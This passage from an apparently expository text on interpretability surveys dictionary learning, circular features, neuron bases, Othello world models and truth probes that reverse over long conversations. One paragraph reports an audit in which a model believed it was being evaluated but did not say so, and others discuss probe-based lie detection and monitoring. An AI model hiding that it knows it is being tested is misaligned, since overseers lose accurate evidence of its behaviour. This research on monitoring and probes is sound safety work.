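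According to the theorem, any other dictionary that describes every state exactly must allow at least K active features. If it has the same size and limit as the original, it is the original with its features reordered. A dictionary with even one fewer feature must sometimes use at least twice as many features to describe a text.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree", which saves effort by replacing two words. But to describe a tree standing alone, this person needs another word, "nosidewalk", and has to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Activities cannot be negative, so the person cannot simply subtract "sidewalk" from "sidewalktree". The ordinary words "tree" and "sidewalk" describe more scenes with less effort.

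Keeping the words "tree" and "sidewalk" and adding "sidewalktree" as a shortcut would not work, because the features are graded. One scene may have a tree activity of 3 and a sidewalk activity of 0.5, and another may have 1 and 2. A combined word fixes the ratio between the two, so it describes only scenes with that ratio, and covering every ratio would take infinitely many words. If trees and sidewalks were simply present or absent, one extra word would be enough, because there would be only one way for them to occur together.

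The theorem's condition on variety reflects this by requiring that, for every set of K features, the activities vary too freely to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. Features that were only on or off could take only finitely many combinations of values, and when K is 2 or more these would always fit. The proof of uniqueness, which is the best argument for unique atoms, therefore depends on features being graded, so it would be a mistake to cite graded internal states as evidence against atoms.

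### Three predictions

Real dictionaries are probably too small to hold every atom, and they only approximate the states. Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem for this situation, which they call the recovery principle. Roughly, a small dictionary that reconstructs states nearly as well as possible must contain the commonest atoms. It recovers an atom whenever

p ≥ C × T(m)

where p is the proportion of texts in which the atom is active, m is the size of the dictionary, T(m) is the sum of these proportions for all atoms after the m commonest, and C is a constant.

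This guarantee can be weak. If the second most common atom is a quarter as common as the most common, the third a ninth as common, and so on, a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only about twice as many atoms. In simulations with known atoms, autoencoders recovered many more than the theorem guarantees.

The principle leads to three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on embedding models from Google and Nvidia. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually for search. The researchers trained autoencoders on the vectors for 90 million texts, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

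They predicted that many features in a small dictionary would reappear in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 73% of the directions for Google's model and 69% for Nvidia's had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they matched features by the texts that activated them instead of by direction, the figures were 60% and 66%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory implies.

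They also predicted that dictionaries trained on different data would overlap. They compared five collections of text, including one made up only of datasets built from Wikipedia and one without any such datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across pairs of collections. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most, produced matches of at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Similarity between the collections alone therefore does not explain the result for autoencoders.

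The remaining prediction about splitting is that if a medium-sized dictionary has lost a broad feature, a large enough one should have both the broad feature and the narrow ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on initial letters, places and species. On average, broad and narrow features both matched the known categories best in the two largest dictionaries. The table below follows the feature for the initial letter "a" in Google's model, giving the proportion of inputs beginning with each pair of letters that activated it.

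| Dictionary size | ab | ah | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 features, a separate feature had taken over most of the "ab" inputs. Its direction was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" direction from the largest dictionary plus 0.36 times the "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. Combining "a" and "ab" in one feature helps an autoencoder that can use only a few features at once, because it leaves room for another. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, the dip disappeared.

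Molecules could also explain some features with apparently unrelated meanings. One feature in a 4,096-feature dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate features for each.

### How far the case for atoms goes

These results answer part of the objection from unstable dictionaries. A broad feature that splits may still have been a unit, since it can return, and the recovery principle allows the rarer part of a dictionary to vary. But the theorems only describe what would be true if there were atoms, and autoencoders might produce overlapping dictionaries for other reasons.

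The standard for a match was also loose. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions in thousands of dimensions would be much further apart, but two directions that match by this standard may share only about half of their squared length. Even so, more than a quarter of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries did not persist, and between 41% and 74% did not match across pairs of data collections. The theory does not predict how many should have matched, so it is unclear what result would have refuted it.

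Hierarchies cause a further problem. The uniqueness theorem requires features to occur in every combination, but a text about dogs is always about animals, so the dog feature never occurs without the animal feature. Suppose that a text has an animal activity of 1 and a dog activity of 2. Its state is the same under both of these descriptions:

(1 × animal) + (2 × dog) = (2 × animal) + 2 × (dog − 0.5 × animal)

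The description on the right uses a different direction for dogs and a different amount of the animal feature, but it fits every text just as well. Peng and colleagues prove that large dictionaries should still recover when each feature is active, but the directions are no longer unique. An atom that is always active on the same texts but has no definite direction is a weaker kind of unit than the original equation suggests.

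The interactions that Houghton and colleagues measured raise a similar difficulty. The hypothesis can account for the interaction for "walk" as a verb by adding a feature. But that feature would occur only when the features for "walk" and "verb" both did, which again violates the condition for uniqueness, and it resembles "sidewalktree" more than "tree". If we can add a feature for every combination of word and context, the equation will fit almost any network, so the hypothesis is informative only if the number of features stays manageable.

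The experiments show that the topic of a text contributes a fairly stable direction across many texts. Because they used one vector for each text, they do not address whether the state at the word "bank" in the middle of a sentence consists of atoms. Peng and colleagues name the states inside language models as a natural next test.

### Circles and curves

The features discussed so far each have a single direction, but some features seem to need more than one. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Josh Engels and colleagues looked for multidimensional features that can't be split into independent features with fewer dimensions. They grouped the directions in autoencoder dictionaries by similarity and examined what each group contributed to the state. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found one group that represented the days of the week in order around a circle and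 another that did the same for the months.

If Monday is at (1, 0) on such a circle, the other days follow at intervals of about 51 degrees. Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). They share the first coordinate, so that coordinate alone cannot distinguish them. A circle also suits arithmetic with days, because adding two days is always a rotation of about 103 degrees, even across the end of a week.

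To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the models' internal state to another day's place on the circle. The models' answers shifted towards the correct answer for the new day, and in some layers this worked nearly as well as replacing the whole state.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a more elaborate case in an October 2025 article on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* about how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict a break when the next word will not fit. It receives tokens of varying lengths, so it must compute how many characters the line already contains. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each character count and found that the averages lay along a curve almost entirely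 within six dimensions. Nearby counts had similar states, and the curve bent so that distant counts remained easy to distinguish.

The model compares this curve with another one for the width of the line. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the two match best when the line is nearly full. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks, but its other predictions changed little. When they replaced the position for one count with the position for another, the predicted break moved accordingly. They also found that inserting "@@", a marker used in records of code changes, could divert the attention heads and disrupt the prediction.

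A defender of the view that features are atoms with one direction each can reply that a curve may consist of several overlapping graded features. Suppose three features, with directions at right angles, respond to counts near 10, 20 and 30. As the count goes from 10 to 20, their activities go from (1, 0, 0) through (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Past 20, they turn towards (0, 0, 1). With more features and smoother overlaps, this path becomes a curve. Peng and colleagues show that correlated activities are enough to produce such shapes, and that small sets of features from their dictionaries recover the shapes for dates and colours.

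This reply accurately describes what the states look like, but it doesn't fully explain how the model uses them. Describing the days as seven separate features leaves out that Tuesday is next to Monday, and the rotation depends on that order. Gurnee and colleagues found individual features for ranges of character counts, but thought that describing the mechanism in terms of them made it seem more complicated than it is. Guarini argued that the machinery that uses a tensor product determines what the product's constituents are. By the same reasoning, the whole curve is the unit if attention heads rotate all of it.

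Circles and curves are therefore compatible with atomic features, though they count against the view that every unit has exactly one direction. An atomic feature only has to keep its identity across contexts and combine with other features by addition, and a plane or a curve can do both. Stronger evidence against atoms would be that the circle for the days of the week moves or changes its role from one context to another. The interventions don't exclude this, since each tested a narrow range of prompts.

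### Neurons as the units

Some researchers now doubt that a learned dictionary is necessary. A neuron in a feed-forward block adds one fixed vector to the state, scaled by how active the neuron is, and the model's own weights determine that vector. Researchers moved away from using neurons as units because many respond to inputs that are unrelated to each other.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron may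 therefore have a single content, judged by its effects, even if its inputs suggest several.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations for each input increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some had several, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally had a role related to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues note that whether a neuron seems to have one meaning can depend on what we count as one concept.

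Their colleague Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and proposes that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer made sense. Cammarata attributes both findings to flaws in the model's design and in the tools for studying it. In a model trained on the same data with later design improvements, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He presents the wider claim about neural networks as a working hypothesis.

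If neurons turn out to be good units, the search for atoms behind them may have been unnecessary. That would not by itself show that a network has a fixed code, because a neuron's vector stays the same even when its role varies, and some neurons, such as the one for Colorado, have more than one role. It also would not show that learned features are unreal, since the same state can be both a sum of neuron outputs and a sum of dictionary directions.

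### The search for a complete dictionary

Nobody has produced a complete dictionary for a large language model. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features and covered only the middle of the model. Ronge and colleagues report that the Anthropic team thought a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger, but did not say precisely what would make a set complete. Under the theory of atoms, a complete dictionary would contain all M atoms, but nobody knows what M is.

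The groups that led this search have since changed their priorities. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more immediately on safety. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

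Some of the reasons are practical and have no bearing on whether atoms exist. Lindsey explains that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need to inspect internal states to find out why a model misbehaved. He also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. This is some evidence against a small, tidy set of atoms, but only weak evidence against atoms in general, because a network with hundreds of millions of them would be just as hard to describe completely.

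Translating internal states into ordinary language has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. As with a sparse autoencoder, training rewards accurate reconstruction, but this method encodes the vector as a passage of English instead of a list of active features. It needs no fixed dictionary of directions, and the words in a description can modify one another. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

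## When one direction changes its meaning during a conversation

The experiments on circles and curves each used a narrow range of prompts, so they could not show whether a direction keeps its meaning when the context changes a lot. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a direction that separates true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation can rank the false ones above the true ones by the end. This looks like content variation, in which the same vehicle carries different content in different contexts. But a direction can also seem to change its meaning because a researcher has mislabeled it, as happened in research on the board game Othello.

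### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as E3 or F4, without the rules or any information about the board, and had to predict a legal next move.

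After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation does not explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one particular move out of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

To test whether the network tracked the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activation vectors. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares, only slightly fewer than they did on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

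Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description by training linear probes to identify whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were correct about 99.6% of the time in the best layer, compared with 75% for linear probes for colour.

Suppose a value of +1 along some direction means the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move, and −1 means it belongs to the opponent. A black disc has a value of +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. If a researcher labels this direction "black", its meaning seems to reverse with every move, and a linear probe cannot use it to pick out the black discs. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply the value by a second value, which is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The product is +1 for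 a black disc on every turn.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. They added a vector to the network's state to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.72 without the added vector. Li and colleagues' more complicated intervention had worked about as well, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

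The network probably relies on more than the board. Late in a game, it often determines the legal moves before the layer where the probes can recover the whole board. But changing the board directions still changed its predictions at that stage of the game.

Later research has mostly supported the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how accurate a probe could be without any information about discs changing colour. A classifier given only who had played on each square, and how long ago, was about 80% accurate. The linear probe for colour was only about 74% accurate, so its score is no evidence that the network computes which discs have changed colour. The linear probe for "mine" and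 "theirs" was 99% accurate.

The direction therefore means "belongs to the player about to move" throughout the game. Which colour that is depends on whose turn it is, just as "I" refers to different people depending on who is speaking. The direction's meaning seemed to change because it was poorly labelled, by colour.

### A probe for factual answers

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, the DeepMind researchers Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary language models, which have no board to check the labels against. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They wrote sets of yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and made "yes" the factual answer to half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded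 its activation vector at the answer. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish factual answers from false ones.

Because Lampinen and colleagues supplied both answers, they could measure how the model's states distinguished them whatever the model itself would have answered. They summarised the results in a margin score:

margin = sum over all questions of (probe score for the factual answer − probe score for the false answer)

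Suppose a test has two questions. For the first, the probe scores the factual answer 3 and the false answer −1. For the second, it scores them 1 and 0. The margin is (3 + 1) + (1 − 0) = 5. If the scores after a conversation are −2 and 1 for the first question and −1 and 1 for the second, the margin becomes (−2 − 1) + (−1 − 1) = −5.

A negative margin means that the probe tends to rank the answers in the wrong order, whereas a margin near zero would mean that it no longer distinguished them. Changes that affect both answers equally don't alter the margin. If a conversation lowered all four scores by 2, for example, the margin would stay the same.

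### Opposite day

In their first test, Lampinen and colleagues put a short exchange before the questions. The user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of the real answers. The model's scripted replies follow this rule, for example by agreeing that the Earth is larger than the sun. After the announcement, the probe separated factual and false answers much less well, and after two examples it tended to score false answers higher than factual ones. A similar probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. They found both reversals in another model, Qwen3 14B.

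They did not conclude that the model had changed its view of the facts. Developers train chat models to answer factually, so in ordinary conversations the factual answer is also the one the model is expected to give. A probe trained only on such conversations could detect either property. On opposite day, the expected answer is no longer the factual one, and the probe tracked the expected answer.

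Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on general questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, labelling the factual answer as factual in both cases. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would fail on half of these examples. They used the retrained probe for the rest of their main experiments.

### Reversals over longer conversations

Lampinen and colleagues then tested the retrained probe on two longer conversations. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which are energy centres in some Indian religious traditions, and eventually claims to be a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but they replayed the text as if it had and asked their questions at different points.

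In both conversations, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage that were factual:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
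| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the clearer case because there is less doubt about whether its claims are true. For the questions about consciousness, Lampinen and colleagues had to decide which answers count as factual. They treated the model's denial that it has subjective experiences as factual, but philosophers disagree about whether such denials are true.

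Several further experiments suggest that the change depends on the role the model is playing. In one scripted conversation, two language models argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn, which would be odd if it had gradually come to accept one position. Lampinen and colleagues also extended the chakras conversation with a final exchange in which the user asks the model to review its behaviour and the model criticises its earlier claims. The margin for questions about chakras recovered much of the way but remained below zero.

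Stories had much less effect than conversations. When the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for related questions hardly changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversation about consciousness did. Both the stories and the conversations contained false claims, so the presence of such claims alone does not explain the reversals. It seems to matter whether the model made the claims in its own voice or as part of a story.

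The changes seem to occur whether or not the model wrote its side of the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found similar changes when they held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. The reversals were somewhat weaker in a smaller version with 12 billion parameters, and a version with 4 billion showed little change. The smallest model may be worse at using earlier parts of the conversation.

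### Interventions with opposite effects

A reversal in a probe's output does not show that later processing treats the direction differently. Lampinen and colleagues looked for evidence that it does by changing the model's state just before it answered. They found a direction at that point that predicted whether "yes" was the factual answer, and pushed the state along it. This made the model more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. After the conversation about consciousness, the push had much the same effect as it did without a conversation.

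The chakras result matters because the content can vary between contexts only if the rest of the system responds differently in them. But a different response is not enough to show that the content has changed. A spy might keep a notebook of ships' true positions, reporting them accurately to one side and reversing them for the other. Changing an entry would have opposite effects on the two reports, although the entry means the same in both cases. Similarly, the direction in Gemma might still indicate the factual answer after the chakras conversation, while the rest of the network produces the opposite answer.

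Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that these interventions do not test the direction used for their main results, which they measured after the answer rather than before it. That direction may therefore have no effect on the model's behaviour. They also studied few conversations and concepts, did not find the mechanism behind the changes, and could not rule out that asking a question affects the role the model is playing.

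### Three ways to read the reversals

The direction probably did not switch from standing for truth to standing for falsehood during the chakras conversation. Even at the end, on the general questions, the probe still ranked factual answers about science above false ones. If the direction had come to stand for falsehood, those answers should have changed places too. Any change in meaning would have to apply only to statements about chakras, and then it seems more natural to say that those statements moved along the direction than that the direction changed its meaning.

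On another reading, the probe always tracked something that normally goes with truth, such as being correct for the model's current role, rather than truth itself. This would be the same kind of solution as in Othello. It explains why the margin swings when the model changes sides in an argument, and why a story, which leaves the model in its usual role, has little effect. It also explains the results on general questions, since a mystic who believes in chakras may still accept that sound does not travel through a vacuum.

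The retrained probe was no longer sensitive to the opposite-day instruction, which seems to be a problem for this reading. But the retrained direction could stand for what the current character accepts, rather than what the character has to say. Someone playing opposite day says that the Earth is larger than the sun without accepting it, while the mystic accepts the claims about chakras.

The remaining reading is that the direction has a fixed content only relative to a role. It stands for truth about the world when the model plays its usual assistant and for something else when the model plays the mystic, and no single description fits both. The Othello solution is like the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, whereas this reading is like a list of whom "I" refers to for each speaker. Such a list is needed only if the direction behaves in some roles in a way that we couldn't predict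 from a general rule.

New conversations could help to decide between the readings, because each makes different predictions:

| Reading | Later in the conversation, in the same role | In a new role whose opinions are known |
|---|---|---|
| The content changed | The direction's meaning may shift again | Nothing definite follows |
| The content is "correct for the current role" | The meaning stays the same | The role's opinions predict the probe's output |
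| The content is fixed only relative to a role | The meaning stays the same | The researcher has to work out the meaning again |

Researchers would also need to consider two explanations in which the content does not change. The direction might still stand for truth while the model misrepresents the facts about chakras. Or the model might still carry the correct information along a different direction, which would be vehicle variation. Researchers could look for that information with a new probe trained on answers given within the chakras conversation. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that adding text changed the direction that separates true statements from false ones and usually widened the separation.

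### What truth probes track

Other experiments also suggest that many probes for truth track something else. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, they placed both the character's false answer and the usual assistant's true answer after the same instruction to play the character. They measured how often a probe ranked a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.3 70B, one existing probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when the instruction no longer indicated which answer was true.

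In another of their tests, the model was told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but the true answer came in round brackets and only the false answer followed the instruction. Seven of the eight existing probes favoured the false answer. The eighth favoured the true answer, but it had ranked true and false answers the wrong way round in other tests. Most of these probes seem to have responded more to whether an answer followed the instruction than to whether it was true.

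Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts together with questions the model was told to answer incorrectly, which is close to Lampinen and colleagues' use of opposite day. The new probe scored 0.98 on the answers placed after the same character instruction. It scored at least 0.90 for every model tested, including Gemma 3 27B, where Lampinen and colleagues found their reversals.

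So at least one direction in Gemma can keep tracking the usual assistant's view while the model plays a character with different beliefs. The choice of model alone is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast with Lampinen and colleagues' results. The contrast may be due to conversation length, since von Klinski and colleagues tested single questions, or to where in the answer each group measured the state. Running the new probe on the chakras conversation would test this directly.

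In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also found that playing a role need not change a probe's output much. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and probed the models' states for statements that were widely believed at the time but are false. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, training Llama 3.3 70B on examples of a character's speech raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. Prompts alone also had little effect, although the model always identified itself as the character.

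More extensive character training raised the statements by about 0.12. Training on harmful material, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, raised false statements that excused or denied historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the model trained this way defended its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the model trained only on a character's speech. Speaking for a character may therefore differ from adopting its view of the world, and the reversals in Gemma could involve either.

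This evidence counts against the idea that every truth direction stands for what the current character accepts. If that idea were right, Sturgeon and colleagues should have seen prompts cause larger changes. But their prompts mostly described a character, while the chakras conversation contained the model's own claims about the subject of the questions. A persona may affect the model's states more when it has already made a claim than when it has only been described.

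Different probes may also find different directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, ethics and fiction. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others, so the directions they found could separate "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" from a false claim about the same story. But these probes did little better than chance at detecting answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them.

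Ying and colleagues conclude that models have general directions, which track truth in many settings, and specific ones, which track it in only a few. Pushing the model's internal state along a specific direction made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing it along a general one made performance slightly worse. The direction whose meaning looks most stable to a researcher may therefore not be one that the model uses much.

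Other evidence suggests that models use some truth directions, although context affects these directions in more ways than through a change of role. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of statements about a picture, for example that children are playing in water and that the children are wet. The first statement generally affected a truth probe's score for the second, and moving the state for the first statement along the truth direction also moved the state for the second. But unrelated statements often changed the score too. A rule about roles would not explain that effect, which may be simple interference.

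The evidence suggests that truth probes detect more than wording. In one of Garg's comparisons, probes trained on statements about which of two numbers was larger or smaller were right 97% of the time on statements about Spanish vocabulary. A classifier trained on the same examples, but using only their wording, did no better than chance. Not all directions reverse as a conversation goes on. *Don't Ask* (2026) used probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, and compared conversations in which the models were instructed to be at one extreme or the other. From the second turn to the tenth, the probes separated the extremes in the right order in all 32 combinations of model and concept, although the separation was unclear in one.

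The reversals in Gemma seem more likely to result from a misleading label than from a change in what the direction represents. The label "correct for the current role" fits most of Lampinen and colleagues' results, but it remains a hypothesis because a role's opinions are harder to check than the state of an Othello board.

### Words that take on new neighbours

The effect of context on meaning is easier to see when the context supplies the whole structure than in the chakras conversation, where researchers had to infer what had changed from a probe. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed familiar words at the points of a grid or a ring. They generated a list of words by moving at random between neighbouring points, then gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B. The meanings the words had from training were unrelated to their places in the layout. As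 the list grew longer, the model's states for the words came to reflect the layout, with neighbouring words closer together.

Researchers can measure this by adding up the squared distances between the states of neighbouring words. Suppose "apple", "bird" and "car" lie in that order on a line, and each word's state is a single number. If the states begin at 0, 5 and 1, the total is 25 + 16 = 41. If they move to 0, 1 and 2, the total falls to 1 + 1 = 2. The total would also fall if all three states became identical, so researchers also check whether words that are far apart in the layout have states that are far apart.

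This context-dependence is more constructive than the reversals in Gemma. A word's position among the model's states comes to carry information about the word's place in a layout that exists only in the prompt. The same position could carry different information after a list from another layout.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models that infer such a layout often cannot apply it flexibly to another task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) found that examples of the task can help. In its experiments, a model first receives a list of fruits whose order reflects a layout, then a few pairs of fruits that lie two steps apart in that layout, such as "lime" and "fig". The weakened sense of representation requires a model to use the information as well as carry it, so an inferred layout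 may not qualify until the prompt gives the model a task that uses it.

### Methods that allow for change

A sparse autoencoder applies the same dictionary at every position in a text, without using what came before. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this builds in an assumption that concepts occur independently from one moment to the next and follow the same statistics throughout. They found that language models' states do not fit this assumption, because the states occupy more dimensions as a text goes on and the correlations between them depend on the context.

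Their alternative, temporal feature analysis, divides each state into a part predictable from the earlier context and a remainder that carries new information. If the current state is (4, 3) and the earlier states predict (3, 1), the remainder is (1, 2). In a long conversation, a role the model has already adopted should contribute mostly to the predictable part, and a surprising new word mostly to the remainder.

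Separating the two could help researchers notice when a direction's behaviour depends on something that has built up over many turns. To learn what the direction represents, they would still need a description like "mine" and "yours", and interventions that test it in more than one role.

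## How different internal states could share a content

If the same content can have different vehicles, and the same vehicle can have different contents, something must determine when two states share a content. In a fixed code this is easy, because the same unit always has the same meaning. Critics of non-atomic representation argue that without such units no two states would ever share a content:

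1. If representations are not atomic, the content of each state depends on its relations to all the system's other states.
2. Two systems, or one system at two times, almost never have exactly the same relations among their states.
3. Therefore, two states almost never have the same content.
4. Generalisation, disagreement and error all require states to share contents.

The generalization "People who are thirsty and believe the tap works will turn it on" applies to many people only if they can all have that belief. Two people disagree about whether dogs bite only if one denies what the other believes. A state caused by a horse misrepresents it as a dog only if the state has the same content as when a dog is there. If its content changed with the occasion, the state might correctly represent something else. The objection therefore threatens the weakened sense of representation, which requires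 that states can be in error.

### Similarity instead of identity

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a state's content is its position in a space of possible states. He illustrated this with a space for faces, in which each dimension is a property such as nose width, and faces that look alike are close together. His diagram had three dimensions, but he thought people's real space for faces probably had at least twenty. Two people's states need not have identical contents if their positions are similar enough, much as Smolensky thought that approximately the same coffee vector could function as a symbol.

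Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that similar contents cannot replace identical ones. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Similarity is also not transitive. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not like explosions. Explanations of behaviour also need more than similarity, since someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation, however similar, and animals survive by distinguishing a landscape that contains a tiger from a similar one without a tiger.

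Similar things, unlike identical ones, are alike only in some respects, and it can matter which. This is a good argument against replacing identity of content with overall similarity, but it does not show that states need identical vehicles to have identical contents. Two people may write "dead" in very different handwriting, for example, and the word still means the same thing.

Fodor and Lepore also argue that Churchland has no way to measure similarity of content. Closeness in the space for faces predicts resemblance only if the space has the right dimensions. If we replaced nose width with the weight of the face's owner, closeness would no longer predict resemblance. To compare two people's spaces, we would have to know whether the dimensions mean the same in both, and the appeal to similarity was supposed to avoid that question.

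People's spaces probably do differ in their dimensions. Suppose Ann thinks Nebraska is a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and Ben has never heard of Guadalajara. Ann's space has a dimension for distance from Guadalajara that Ben's lacks. We cannot work out from the geometry how many such differences their concepts of Nebraska could have and still be similar.

There is also the question of what gives a dimension its content. If a dimension gets its content from its position in some further space, the same question arises about that space. Churchland came to rely partly on causal relations to the world, so that a dimension might stand for redness because of its connection with red things. Fodor and Lepore ask why a state couldn't then stand for dogs because of its connection with dogs. If it could, its position would not be needed to explain its content.

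### Comparing distances between states

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accept that content depends on relations between states but deny that we need to match the dimensions. They compare the distances between states instead. Suppose one network has two units and another has three, and they respond to three colours as follows:

| Colour | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
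| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Yellow | (3, 0) | (1, 7, 1) |
| Blue | (0, 4) | (1, 1, 9) |

In network A, the distances are 3 from red to yellow, 4 from red to blue and 5 from yellow to blue. In network B, they are 6, 8 and 10. The distances in B are twice those in A, so the correlation between the two sets is 1, the highest possible value. The researcher needs to know only which state each network produced for each colour, not what any unit means.

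Laakso and Cottrell applied this method to networks they had trained to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave different networks different input codes, and compared these codes to the sense organs of different species. Three codes presented 12 measurements of each sample's light, as decimals, binary digits or bumps of activity across several units. The fourth gave the network only the sample's serial number, one digit per input unit. The network could still learn from this because the samples were in order of colour.

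In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units, the units between input and output. Networks that received the same code but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87. Across the three codes based on light, the correlations were above 0.8, but these codes were already similar, with correlations of about 0.6 to nearly 1 between their inputs. The serial numbers were a harder test because their distances were almost unrelated to those in the other codes. Networks trained on them correlated somewhat less with the rest.

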